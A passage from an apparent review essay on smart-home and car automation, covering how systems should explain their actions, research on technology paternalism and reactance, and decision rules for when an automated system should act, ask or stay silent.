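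Drivers who heard only about the action strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. When the voice didn't announce the action, giving the reason made no difference to how often drivers strayed. Drivers who heard both stayed on the road best, but they also reported the worst feelings on a questionnaire about anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Drivers felt best when they heard the reason alone.

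Reasons also raised "machine acceptance" from 21.35 to 24.32. Drivers rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "reliable" and "dominant" described the car. The score seems to be the sum of these four ratings out of ten, so the average rating rose from about 5.3 to 6.1. Because "dominant" counts towards acceptance, a driver who found the car more domineering would have raised its score, so the result is weak evidence on whether reasons left drivers feeling more in charge.

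The driving result is also weaker than it looks. Koo and colleagues measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and the messages affected only one. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still show a difference this clear about 6% of the time. For the result on feelings, the averages printed in the paper run in the opposite direction to the scale it describes, so only the direction given in the text is usable.

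Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers passive, as if the car were now responsible for steering too, or left them wondering why the car was braking. They didn't test either explanation. They recommend giving both the action and the reason when safety is critical, and the reason alone otherwise.

Despite this result, messages about actions may still be useful in a heating system. A voice announcing that a car is braking adds little because drivers can already hear and feel it, but residents can't hear the heating go down, and the room takes an hour to feel cold. Residents can also read two short sentences whenever they like, while a driver has about a second to take in a message.

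### What people want a smart home to tell them

In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) studied 20 people aged 20 to 33 in a laboratory that looked like a living room. Each participant acted out 12 scenes, such as waking up and wanting to turn on the light, while a researcher operated the appliances as if a learning system had predicted what the participant wanted. In some scenes the system turned on the wrong appliance, or acted too early or too late. The system asked permission, reported what it had done, or did neither. Some messages gave the system's confidence, either as "high" or "low" or as 80% or 20%.

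Participants generally didn't want the system to act silently. One found it "quite disrespectful" that the system turned on the television without asking. Most wanted the system to ask when its confidence was low and to act without asking when it was high. They also cared about the consequences of a mistake. One participant wanted the system to ask before turning on gas, but he didn't mind a mistake that he could undo at a switch he was walking towards anyway.

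These preferences resemble a rule that Bellotti and Edwards proposed in 2001. If there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system should act and make it easy to correct the result. If there is significant doubt, it should ask the user to confirm. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. The participants also considered how serious a mistake would be, which the rule leaves out.

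Participants had mixed feelings about messages that stated the system's confidence. They were interested in these messages mainly while they could still stop or change the action, and one considered the figure unnecessary once the system had acted. Some found the figure hard to interpret. One wondered whether 20% confidence in one thing meant 80% confidence in the opposite, and another took any such figure as a sign that the product wasn't finished. Nine preferred numbers and seven preferred words such as "high".

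After a mistake, many participants wanted to know the reason, especially if the system had been confident. One wanted to know which of her actions had led to the mistake so that she could weaken the connection. Without reasons, people made up their own, guessing that the system had measured their body temperature or detected that they were facing the television. One participant kept staring at the light switch in the hope of making the system more confident that he wanted the light on. Chiang and colleagues call this strategy "complying", because people repeat whatever behaviour they think the system has learned. This is a good argument for giving reasons, since the system should adapt to its users rather than make them adapt to it.

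The study also found that, of the 11 participants who mentioned how fast the system should learn, nine expected it to know their habits within a week. A heating system that needs several weeks will disappoint such people unless its makers tell them so before it first acts.

A few participants didn't want to know more and cared only that the right appliance came on. The others were reacting to a new device during a single session, and might lose interest after a winter of reading the same message every morning. Chiang and colleagues also tested no explanation other than confidence, so their study can't show which kind of message people find most useful.

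### Measuring perceived transparency

Designers can use a questionnaire to find out whether users feel well informed. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) provides one that measures both how transparent a product seems to users and how transparent they want it to be. Each scale has the same ten items, which users rate from 1 to 7, but the items begin "It seems transparent to me" on the perception scale and "It should be transparent to me" on the need scale. The endings include what the product is doing at the moment, what it will do next, why it behaves the way it does, how accurately it works and what personal data it uses. No item covers the product's past actions, so the scales would miss the benefit of a good record of them.

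Asking users both how clear the system is and how clear it should be shows where it gives too little information and where it gives too much. Suppose the resident rates the clarity of the heating's current activity at 6 but thinks it should be 4, and rates the clarity of its reasons at 2 but thinks it should be 6. The designer could then cut some of the status messages and add explanations. An overall rating of the system's transparency would not have shown the need for either change.

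In the first of three studies, 191 people rated how transparent their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot seemed, and how much they needed each to be transparent. The chatbot scored lowest on transparency and highest on need, and the washing machine scored the reverse. Across people, though, the two scores were not significantly related, so designers can't infer one from the other. In the second study, 23 professionals who design or test products found the rating scales easy to use.

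The third study tested whether the perception scale responds to a change in design. A humanoid robot guessed the ages of 73 participants and identified a plant that they held up. It also explained to some of them how it had done this. Perceived transparency averaged 4.69 with the explanations and 3.96 without. The need for transparency did not differ significantly between the groups and averaged 5.87, so even the participants who heard explanations wanted more than they got. Participants cared most about how far they could trust the robot and what personal data it used, and least about how it worked and what it would do next. Residents might well care more about what a heating system will do next, because its actions can leave them cold.

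The scales measure how well informed people feel, not how much they understand. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, its explanations were scripted, and its "guess" was the age the participant had entered in a form, plus one year. The explanations still made the robot seem more transparent.

Feeling informed also seems to differ from feeling in control. The participants' ratings of how controllable the robot was had a correlation of only 0.16 with perceived transparency, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The participants had little to control in a short scripted conversation, so a heating system might give a different result. The scales did not measure whether explanations make a system feel less paternalistic.

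### What to show and when to stay silent

Telling users too much can defeat the purpose of telling them anything. If the heating changes the temperature four times a day in each of five rooms and reports every change, the resident gets 140 messages a week. If seven of those changes are mistakes, she has to read 20 messages for each one that needs her attention. She will probably stop reading them, and then she is no better off than with a system that reports nothing.

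Cars can give drivers too little information or too much. In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) want drivers to be able to tell at a glance whether a function is on. In two cars they examined, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but no longer working properly. If there is no sound, a driver who is watching the road, as she should be, could easily miss the change and notice the problem only when the car drifts. A Tesla display showed much more, including the surrounding cars and lane markings the system had detected. Carsten and Martens think this helps build trust, but it draws the driver's eyes away from the road, and she has to work out for herself what is missing from the picture. They consider it better suited to cars that don't need constant supervision.

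The heating system could always show its current state on a dial or the phone's home screen, where it interrupts nobody. Messages about the next action are worth an interruption when the resident can still change the outcome and might want to. Reasons, confidence and records can mostly wait until she asks. Chiang and colleagues recommend something similar for smart homes, with a default amount of information that the household chooses, further explanation on request, and a page where residents can review past actions. They would have a new system ask for permission. Once it has proved reliable, it could offer to switch to notifications when its confidence is high.

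However, the resident can request information only if she realises there is something to ask about. If she doesn't know the heating has gone down, she won't open the app to find out why. The permanent display helps only if she can see it from bed.

It is also harder than it seems to decide when the system should stay silent, because it can report only the exceptions it detects. Sending messages only about exceptions would fit Bellotti and colleagues' advice to use alert boxes sparingly because they irritate people. But on the morning when the resident is ill in bed, the sensors give the same readings as on any workday after she has left, so the system follows its usual timetable with high confidence and sends nothing. A rule based on confidence therefore fails in the cases that annoyed Chiang and colleagues' participants most, when the system has high confidence in a wrong conclusion.

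The designer could instead decide whether to send a message according to how much harm a mistake would do. Turning off a lamp in an empty hall needs no message even if the system is only 60% sure. Turning down the heating in a bedroom in January may need one even at 95%, at least if the resident has told the system that she is ill or often at home. She would get some unnecessary messages on days when she is out, but she can easily ignore them.

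## The case against systems that override people for their own good

Critics of technology paternalism object to systems overriding their users, so explaining the override doesn't answer them. If a heating system limits the temperature to 19 degrees to help a resident sleep, a message on her phone can tell her why she is cold, but she still can't turn the heating up.

### What philosophers mean by paternalism

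Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the encyclopedia definition of paternalism, also breaks it into three conditions. An action towards another person is paternalistic if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented to it, and it is done to make her better off. Consent can be hard to judge. If the resident set the 19-degree limit herself last summer, she consented to it, but she may have changed her mind by January.

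Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to make sure he knows about the danger, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist might hold him back anyway. A heating system that advises against 22 degrees but then allows it follows the soft version.

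*Essays on Technology Paternalism*, Rochi's (2024) doctoral dissertation on smart products, quotes a 1985 definition that makes consent less important. Under this definition, an action is paternalistic if it is meant mainly to benefit another person and whoever takes it doesn't treat her agreement or disagreement as relevant. A system that never asks the user is therefore paternalistic even on nights when 19 degrees suits her.

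A system can also be paternalistic without refusing a request. The paper *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes unjustified paternalism as changing a person's options, without enough justification, to those that someone else considers best for her. A heating app whose temperature slider stops at 19 degrees would do this. According to the paper, such cases can arise when someone buys or designs an AI product to help people without understanding their goals and values. For example, the app's makers may be right that a cool bedroom helps people sleep, but not know that a resident reads in bed until two.

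### Four criteria for machines

Pallas and Spiekermann were writing about "ubiquitous computing", the idea that computers would disappear into everyday objects and work without demanding attention. They doubted that such technology could be both calm and under control. *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008) quotes their observation that people need to see and pay attention to a machine to control it, while designers want these machines to be invisible.

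They also warned that coded rules may turn a machine into an "absolute" force. A parent can give in and an official can make an exception, but a program makes only the exceptions someone wrote into it.

Rochi draws four criteria from their work. The seat-belt alarm is the standard example.

| Criterion | Seat-belt alarm | Bedroom limited to 19 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels that the action limits, punishes or otherwise restricts her | The car beeps loudly until she fastens her belt | She wants 22 degrees and can't have them |
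| She can't overrule it without losing functionality | She would need expert knowledge to silence it | She would have to switch off the automatic heating |
| Somebody claims that it is mainly in her interest | The belt protects her in a crash | Cool rooms are good for sleep |
| The technology acts autonomously | A sensor sets off the alarm | The software turns off the radiator |

The alarm is a fairly mild case, because the driver can still drive and can stop the noise by fastening her belt. It meets the first criterion only if she minds it. A driver who always fastens her belt before starting the engine may never hear the alarm, so by these criteria the same car can be paternalistic to one person and not to another. Dworkin's conditions don't depend on anyone's feelings in this way.

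The second criterion is broad. In Rochi's example, an autonomous car slows down against the driver's wishes because accidents are common in the area ahead. The driver can take the wheel, but only by giving up the autonomous driving she paid for. Rochi counts this as having no real way to overrule the car. Temporary interventions like those Schmidt and Herrmann proposed would avoid this loss.

In 2005 the worry was mostly about future products. In *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, Spiekermann reviewed the applications that a leading magazine in the field described in detail between 2002 and 2005, and found that 93% dealt with collecting and analysing information rather than making decisions and acting on them. But shoppers already had similar fears. Focus groups for the German retailer Metro discussed radio tags, the small chips that let a shop identify each item from a distance, and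 Spiekermann lists technology paternalism among the five main threats that emerged.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

American drivers had faced a much stricter device thirty years earlier. From the 1974 model year, a federal safety standard required new cars without automatic protection, such as airbags, to have an ignition interlock. Sensors detected whether the front seats were occupied, and the engine wouldn't start until everyone in front had fastened their belts.

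The interlock annoyed many people. A heavy bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Some owners buckled the belts permanently and sat on top of them, and others had the device disconnected. In October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited the government from requiring interlocks, or any warning buzzer that sounded for longer than eight seconds.

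Opponents of paternalism can cite the repeal as a case in which the public rejected a machine that overruled people for their own good, but it doesn't show how many people would have rejected an interlock that worked well. Some drivers objected to being made to wear a belt at all. Others always wore one but still couldn't start their cars when groceries triggered the sensor. Better sensors would have satisfied only the second group.

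Congress still allowed the government to require a short reminder, which is close to soft paternalism. The car could alert the driver that her belt was unfastened, but then had to let her drive. American states later made seat belts compulsory, starting with New York in 1984, so legislators evidently didn't think that drivers had a right to go without one. But a driver escaping from a fire can break the law and explain herself to a police officer afterwards, whereas an interlock would stop her from starting the car until she fastened her belt.

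Brey (2006) discusses a seat-belt mechanism in an essay on technologies that steer behaviour. He argues that even if this mechanism doesn't violate a basic freedom, it is easy to imagine others that would, such as a navigation system that closes parts of a town to a car whenever the city government sees fit. He also asks whether such technology lets technical experts make decisions that people ought to make democratically, and who remains responsible for what the user does.

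Some interlocks aren't paternalistic. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and courts in several countries order such devices for people convicted of drunk driving. A drunk driver can kill other people, so the main argument for the device is that it protects them. The seat-belt interlock is harder to defend because it mostly protects the person it overrides.

### Who stands behind the machine

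Pallas and Spiekermann stressed that technology only follows the rules people put into it. They said the "real patrons" behind technology paternalism would be the engineers who build the technology, the marketers who sell it, and the regulators who influence its design.

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a paternalistic system. In 2024 Digitalcourage, a German digital rights group, gave one of its negative BigBrotherAwards to technology paternalism as a trend. In the group's award speech, Rena Tangens (2024) complained about the doors of a new German express train, which beep continuously in stations and sound an alarm of more than 70 decibels before they close. She said the railway was following an EU rule meant to help visually impaired passengers. But a representative of a Swiss organisation for blind people said that the signals were too loud and that passengers became disoriented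 when the whole station was beeping. A rail passengers' association suspected that the railway and the manufacturer had misread the rule, which requires only 5 decibels above the surrounding noise.

The alarm isn't strictly paternalistic toward sighted passengers, since they put up with it for someone else's benefit. For blind passengers, it resembles the failure that *Beneficent Intelligence* describes, in which people design help without understanding those who supposedly need it.

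Tangens considers convenient devices more dangerous than annoying ones. Her example is a prototype Deutsche Telekom phone that replaces apps with an AI assistant. A user can ask it to book a flight, a hotel and a good restaurant, but she may not learn whether it chose the restaurant for its food or because the owner paid. This worry is reasonable, but it isn't quite about paternalism. If the assistant serves an advertiser, the claim that it acts for the user's good is false, and the objection is that it deceives her. Pallas and Spiekermann's wording also covers this case, because it requires only that somebody *says* the action is for her good.

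Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, question whether power always lies with the people who introduce a technology. They did fieldwork in British road construction and maintenance, where workers already had to follow health and safety rules. A machine that enforces an existing rule may add little paternalism. The people affected also interpreted the same technology differently. Managers might see satellite tracking in vans as a safety measure, while drivers might see it as an instrument of control, a toy or a status symbol.

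According to Kinder and colleagues, managers and workers both used the language of health and safety for their own ends, and supervised people could sometimes gain power over those who had introduced the system. For instance, a driver could use his tracking record to prove that his shifts were too long. People subject to an automated system therefore don't always simply obey it. This is less true of the resident, who has no union and can't use the 19-degree limit against anyone.

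### The right to the last word

Pallas and Spiekermann allow exceptions to the right to the last word, but they want designers to consider each one very carefully. They also want the people affected to take part in a public debate about these technologies. They mention the Danish "consensus conferences" as a comparable approach, in which lay people debate a technology with experts and try to reach a common position.

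People can keep the right to the last word even when a system is highly automated. Pallas and Spiekermann cite a 2004 proposal for a driver-assistance system that could carry out any manoeuvre by itself. Its designers explicitly wanted drivers to be able to overrule it. Shneiderman later recommended this combination of high automation and high human control.

Nova considers a general ability to overrule machines the most important of the recommendations, because people keep doing things that no sensor has recorded before. He imagines a refrigerator that calls the emergency services because an old woman hasn't opened it for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson. Engineers he talked to often played down such exceptions.

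An override also has to be easy to use. Spiekermann and a colleague designed a scheme that would lock the radio tags on purchases when customers left the shop, and let the customers decide when a tag could communicate again. In theory this gave people more control than a rival scheme. But more than 60% of over 500 participants preferred to destroy the tags at the exit, giving up every later use of them, rather than deal with a complex privacy tool. If residents have to work through a page of settings to have the last word over a thermostat, many may likewise prefer one with no automation at all.

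The right has limits even when it is easy to use. The resident's choice of 22 degrees affects her own sleep and heating bill, so she has a strong claim to decide. Her claim is weaker if a baby shares the room or the neighbours pay part of the bill. The proposal allows for such cases by describing a general right with exceptions, but the moral question then becomes who decides on the exceptions.

### How people react to a lost freedom

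In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of why people resist being overruled, even by someone who is right. He called the motive "reactance". Rochi uses the theory to explain how people respond to paternalistic products. The theory has four steps, which the 19-degree limit can illustrate.

1. Freedom: the resident believes that she can choose the temperature of her bedroom. If she had never expected to choose it, for example in a hotel with central heating, she would have no freedom to lose.
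2. Threat: something makes it harder for her to use this freedom. A ban does so, but a recommendation can too. In Rochi's examples, a smart car may forbid its driver to speed or merely advise her to take a break.
3. Arousal: she becomes motivated to resist the loss. The more important the freedom is to her and the more of it she seems to be losing, the stronger this motive is.
4. Restoration: she tries to get the freedom back. She might search the menus for a way to remove the limit, or buy an electric heater. If neither works, she may come to dislike the product and advise her friends against it.

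The strength of reactance also depends on how hard it is to restore the freedom, a relation Rochi describes as a cubic function. In Brehm's later thinking, people put in only as much effort as they need. If the resident can remove the limit with one tap, she has little reason to react strongly. If she has to search through six menus, her reactance grows as long as she thinks she can succeed and the warmth is worth the trouble. If she would have to replace the boiler, she may give up, and her reactance falls.

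Counting complaints could therefore mislead a company. A limit that is hard to remove may produce more angry calls than one that is impossible to remove, although the second leaves residents with less control. The theory also gives designers a reason to be careful with advice. A system that recommends 19 degrees every evening leaves the choice to the resident, as the right to the last word requires, but she may still feel pushed.

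Reactance is the motivation to resist a restriction, whether or not the restriction is justified. People can resent a fair speed limit or calmly accept a restriction that nobody had the right to impose. Evidence about these reactions helps designers predict whether people will use a product, but it can't settle whether the product should overrule them.

### A questionnaire on perceived paternalism

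Until recently, researchers had little data on whether people experience technology as paternalistic. Spiekermann had studied a related question by surveying about 4,000 people on imagined services, such as an intelligent fridge and a car that adapts its speed. People's intention to use or buy a service depended strongly on how they felt about it, which depended on how much control they thought they would have. But the surveys measured perceived control rather than paternalism, and people can lack control over a machine that doesn't claim to help them.

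Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues (2024) developed a questionnaire on perceived paternalism in a paper also called *Technology paternalism*. They first interviewed 15 people who had experience with smart devices. One man felt disregarded because a device had backed up his data without asking. He could switch the function off, but then he would lose the protection. Others had great confidence in technology's decisions, and some were willing to give up autonomy for safety.

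The researchers collected 89 possible statements from the interviews and earlier publications, and cut them to 28 after experts and consumers assessed them. 280 people in Germany each rated these statements from 1 to 7 for one of nine technologies, such as a smart thermostat, an autonomous car or a phone's autocorrect. The answers fell into three groups, with 16 statements in all. A second sample of 323 people confirmed the grouping.

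| Factor | Example statement | Average rating | Correlation with product autonomy | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited freedom (7 statements) | "The system restricts my freedom." | 3.11 | 0.403 | −0.234 |
| No way to overrule (5 statements) | "I can't overrule the decisions of technology." | 2.81 | 0.387 | −0.151 |
| Welfare intention (4 statements) | "The technology wants the best for me, even if that means overruling me." | 3.38 | 0.464 | 0.175 |

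All three averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so a typical participant didn't find the product very paternalistic. But products that seemed more autonomous had higher overall paternalism scores. The correlation was 0.505, so differences in one account for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

The last column shows that people who felt a product limited their freedom tended to find it less useful, while those who thought it was intended for their welfare tended to find it more useful. The second sample showed the same pattern when participants rated how much the product would help them get things done, with correlations of −0.329 for limited freedom and 0.149 for welfare intention. People may thus welcome a product's protective purpose but still dislike its restrictions.

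The overall score hides this split. Its correlation with usefulness was only −0.094, too weak to distinguish from zero. The score is the average of the three factors. Suppose one thermostat scores 2 on limited freedom, 2 on having no way to overrule it, and 7 on welfare intention, while another scores 5, 5 and 1. Both average 3.7, but the first is meant to help and restricts hardly anyone, and the second is restrictive and nobody thinks it is meant to help. Neither fits the usual idea of paternalism, which combines restriction with good intentions. Rochi's theory says there is no paternalism if any element is missing, but in an average, high scores on some factors can offset a low score on another. Designers would do better to look at the three factors separately.

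The wording of the welfare statements may also explain some of the split. In one, the technology "is allowed to take control" to protect the user. Participants who agreed may have been describing the product or giving it permission. If many were giving permission, it is not surprising that those who agreed also found the product useful.

All these figures are correlations. Feeling restricted may make people find a product useless, but people who already find it useless may be quicker to call it restrictive. The researchers didn't test this by varying how restrictive a product was, and they leave ways of reducing perceived paternalism to future research.

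### Protective products and the wish to use them

The three main studies in the third paper of Rochi's dissertation used the questionnaire to examine whether people are less interested in products they perceive as paternalistic. The studies had 271, 311 and 450 participants, and the first covered smart vacuum cleaners, speakers and watches. Rochi describes the studies as correlational, so they can't establish causation, although the analysis follows a causal model.

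People who perceived more paternalism were less inclined to use a product and more resistant to it. The model also includes a product's autonomy and human-like design, which manufacturers usually consider attractive. Both could apparently make people more interested in a product directly, but they were also associated with a stronger sense of paternalism, which was associated with less interest. For example, a vacuum cleaner that decides when to clean saves its owner work, but she may also feel that it runs her household.

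This is evidence against the assumption, common in research on why people adopt technology, that more support always makes a product more attractive. The statistics fit Rochi's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people who dislike autonomous gadgets rate them poorly on everything. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary how much a product restricts its users while keeping its usefulness the same.

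The link between paternalism and lack of interest was weaker among people who were more involved with the product, had more experience with it, or were keener on such innovations. Rochi calls these analyses exploratory. Experienced users may have learned to get round restrictions, or people who felt patronised may have stopped using the product before gaining much experience.

### Paternalism that people don't notice

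Newer AI assistants can do many things on users' behalf, often without their knowledge. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied whether people recognise when such an assistant goes too far. In a field study, 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios in which the system took varying degrees of initiative. They broadly accepted mild, or "soft", paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action.

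This is consistent with Congress's compromise on seat belts, under which a car could remind the driver to buckle up but could not prevent the engine from starting. It also suggests that designers can build systems that offer help without taking over.

However, participants who resisted the fully autonomous actions did not always see them as reducing their autonomy. Reactance theory would predict that they did, since it explains resistance as an attempt to regain a lost freedom. They may have resisted for other reasons, such as a fear of mistakes, or they may have disliked the actions without being able to say what they had lost.

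Mihale-Wilson concludes that designers can't assume users keep control by default, and that users must be able to tell help from interference. A questionnaire about restricted freedom could miss interference that users don't notice. If an assistant declines a dinner invitation because its user has slept badly all week, and she never learns of the invitation, she can't overrule the decision and will report no loss of freedom.

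## The case for letting systems act without asking

An assistant that declines a dinner invitation without telling its user oversteps. But if it asked her about every message she received, she would be doing her own email again and also closing an extra window each time. The heating system in an earlier example changed the temperature 140 times a week. If the resident spent 15 seconds on each request for permission, she would lose 35 minutes a week.

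Waiting for permission also has consequences. If a user is asleep, or unconscious after a gas leak, a system that requires her approval does nothing, even if she would have wanted it to act.

### Maes on delegation

Pattie Maes argued for delegation in two public debates with Shneiderman, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Her group at the MIT Media Lab built software agents, including Kasbah, which traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and sell within two months, and it would haggle with other people's agents without checking with the student again.

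Maes argued that the old way of using computers no longer suited them. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its user had put there. By 1997 it gave access to a network that other people changed all the time, and many new users couldn't program a video recorder. The number of tasks kept growing too, and an overloaded person eventually has to delegate.

Better controls, the usual remedy for clumsy automation, don't help someone who wants to be rid of the task. Maes said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She accepted that she would never learn about cars, since she preferred to learn about other things and could always call a breakdown service. Her reasoning applies less well to a pilot, who can't call anyone out to fix automation that fails in the air.

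Maes conceded a lot to the other side. She said that users "must never feel out of control" and should be able to bypass an agent. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that agents that are always right would be very hard to build, so she worked on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm.

Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought users wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves, and he warned that operators who can't predict what automation will do may switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help. A colleague photographed one debate with Shneiderman's own autofocus camera, which Maes had described as a sort of agent. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers, so almost all of the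 pictures were out of focus.

Maes compared using an agent to leaving a car with a mechanic. She didn't care how the mechanic did the work as long as the result was satisfactory. But a good mechanic phones before replacing an expensive part. People who delegate a task still want to be asked about some decisions, so a designer has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### A rule for acting and asking

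Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to decide when a system should act without asking in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting or see her calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment on its own.

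A simplified version of his rule uses the probability *p* that the user wants the action, its benefit *B* if she does, the loss *L* if she doesn't, and the loss *c* from asking her.

| Option | Value if she wants the action | Value if she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | B | −L | pB − (1 − p)L |
| Ask, then do as she says | B − c | −c | pB − c |

Comparing the expected values gives three conditions:

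- Acting beats doing nothing when p > L/(L + B).
- Asking beats acting when (1 − p)L > c, so that the harm the question is likely to prevent outweighs the bother.
- Asking beats doing nothing when pB > c.

Suppose the heating system can turn the bedroom down, and p is the probability that the resident is happy with a cooler room. Turning it down has a value of 1 if she is and −4 if she isn't. If the system can't ask her, it should act only when p is above 0.8. If it can ask, and the interruption has a value of −0.2, it should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95. At p = 0.9, for example, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while asking is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

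Now suppose it is three in the morning and a question would wake her, so c is 0.9. Asking beats doing nothing only if p is above 0.9, and it beats acting only if p is below 0.775. No value of p meets both conditions, so the system should never ask. It should act if p is above 0.8 and otherwise leave the heating alone.

This supports Maes's position only in part. When questions become more disruptive, the system acts without asking between 0.8 and 0.95, where it would previously have asked, but does nothing between 0.2 and 0.8. Disruption is therefore a reason to ask less and, for most of the range in this example, to automate less.

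The threshold for acting also depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. He also recommends that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. If it asked a question and she didn't respond, it withdrew.

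### The value of deciding for oneself

The rule counts a question only as a burden. If the system correctly guesses what the resident wants, she gets the full benefit B, whether or not she took part in the decision. When the system acts without asking, a resident who values choosing for its own sake loses something that the calculation leaves out.

A designer could include the value of being consulted in the calculation. If it is worth 0.1 to the resident, the net burden of a question falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the range in which the system should ask widens to between 0.1 and 0.975. But if it were worth more than 0.2, the system should ask her about everything, including things she almost certainly doesn't want. Few people care that much about being consulted on the temperature of the hall, though many would care about a dinner invitation, so the value has to vary by decision.

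The rule isn't paternalistic in itself, because p refers to what the user wants. It becomes paternalistic if the designer replaces what she wants with what is good for her, or decides for her that a cold bedroom is only a small loss. LookOut offered some protection against this by letting users set the values of the outcomes, or just the two thresholds for asking and acting.

### When there is no time to ask

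Danger strengthens the case for acting. Suppose a sensor detects signs of a gas leak outside and the house can close its windows. Closing them when there is no leak does 1 unit of harm, and closing them during a real leak brings 100 units of benefit. Closing them is then better than doing nothing if the probability of a leak exceeds about 1%.

If we again rate the bother of a question at 0.2 and the resident always answers in time, the house should still ask first at any probability from 0.2% to 80%. But if she misses one question in ten, because she is asleep or in the shower, and the windows then stay open, asking beats acting only at probabilities below about 7%. Above that, the expected harm from unanswered questions outweighs the bother saved by avoiding needless alarms.

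An opt-out timer avoids part of this problem, since the windows close unless she objects. In *The House That Saves Me?*, Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) compared such a timer with two alternatives in a tiny house on a German university campus. Their 48 participants, mostly students, sorted coloured cubes while the house gave simulated warnings of a gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry potting soil. For one group, the house only recommended what to do. For another, it announced its plan and acted after 30 seconds unless the participant objected. For a third, it acted immediately, and participants could press a button to stop it.

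Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. During the gas leak, those whose house acted immediately felt more in control than those who had the 30-second timer. During the heat warning, those with the timer felt more in control. Many participants disagreed with the house opening the door and all the windows in response to the heat. In later interviews, one person worried about letting hot air in and another about burglars.

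The gas result suggests that people can feel in control of an event without having made the decision, as long as the system does what they would have done. However, some of the difference between the two versions may come from information rather than the delay. With the timer, participants had to press a button to hear what the danger was before the countdown began, while the other version told them immediately. The question was also about control over the situation, and people can feel that a gas leak is under control without feeling that they control the house.

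Although participants wanted more automation, 37 of the 48 did not want their homes to act completely autonomously, even for warnings. In a second study, 16 people of more varied ages watched videos of the house. Eight preferred opt-out, five preferred opt-in and three couldn't decide. One supporter of opt-out pointed out that they might be unconscious during a fire. Supporters of opt-in worried about being too busy to cancel an unwanted action.

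The same 16 people also considered two suspected hazards, each with a cheap and an expensive response, and said how long a house should wait before acting. Their answers roughly follow the act-or-ask rule.

| Suspected hazard | Automatic action | Median waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Close the windows | 7.5 seconds |
| Fire | Turn on the sprinklers | 2 minutes |
| Poor air | Turn on the air conditioning | 1 minute |
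| Poor air | Buy a new air filter | 24 hours |

Participants' answers varied widely around the medians. Some people wanted the sprinklers on at once, while others would have waited up to 15 minutes to avoid water damage. One participant wanted the house to ask her when she was at home but act by itself in an emergency when she was out. Another thought that some actions should be off limits while she was away. Henkel and colleagues conclude that residents need to be able to customise such systems. Customising also takes attention, but residents can choose the settings before an emergency instead of making decisions during one.

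False alarms could quickly use up people's goodwill. One participant had lived in a student residence where automatic shutters, meant to save energy, woke everyone in the room at six each morning. The participant said that unwanted automation like this makes a person feel "a bit patronized".

### Informing people or choosing for them

The act-or-ask rule would let a system choose for someone whenever it could predict with enough confidence what she wanted. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans, suggests that many people would hesitate to do this even then. The researchers matched each participant with a stranger about to choose between a certain $4 and a gamble with equal chances of paying $10 or nothing. The stranger believed the wrong odds and was going to gamble, but participants knew that the stranger would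 prefer the $4 if informed of the real odds.

Some participants could correct the stranger's mistake and still let the stranger choose. About 86% did so when the stranger had miscalculated the odds, and 88% when the stranger had received wrong information. Other participants could only remove the gamble, so that the stranger received the $4. In this group, only 34% stepped in when the stranger had miscalculated, and 30% when the stranger had been misinformed. Both kinds of help led to the same payment, so they would be equally good if only results mattered.

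A follow-up experiment helped explain the gap. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34% of Americans will help people towards what they want only if the help leaves those people free to choose. Another 35% care about the result and would accept either kind of help. A further 18% also care about the result but think the stranger is better off gambling, which is reasonable because the gamble pays $5 on average.

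*Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, reports a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in 58 countries. They too generally preferred the gentler kind of intervention, though preferences varied widely between and within countries.

In these experiments, people intervened for other people, and a resident may feel differently about a machine that intervenes for her. In the American study, informing the stranger worked as well as removing the gamble, but in a gas leak a message may arrive too late or go unread. The findings therefore give designers a good reason to inform people instead of restricting them when both would work, but they don't show how much safety people would give up to keep the choice.

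### When approval becomes a routine click

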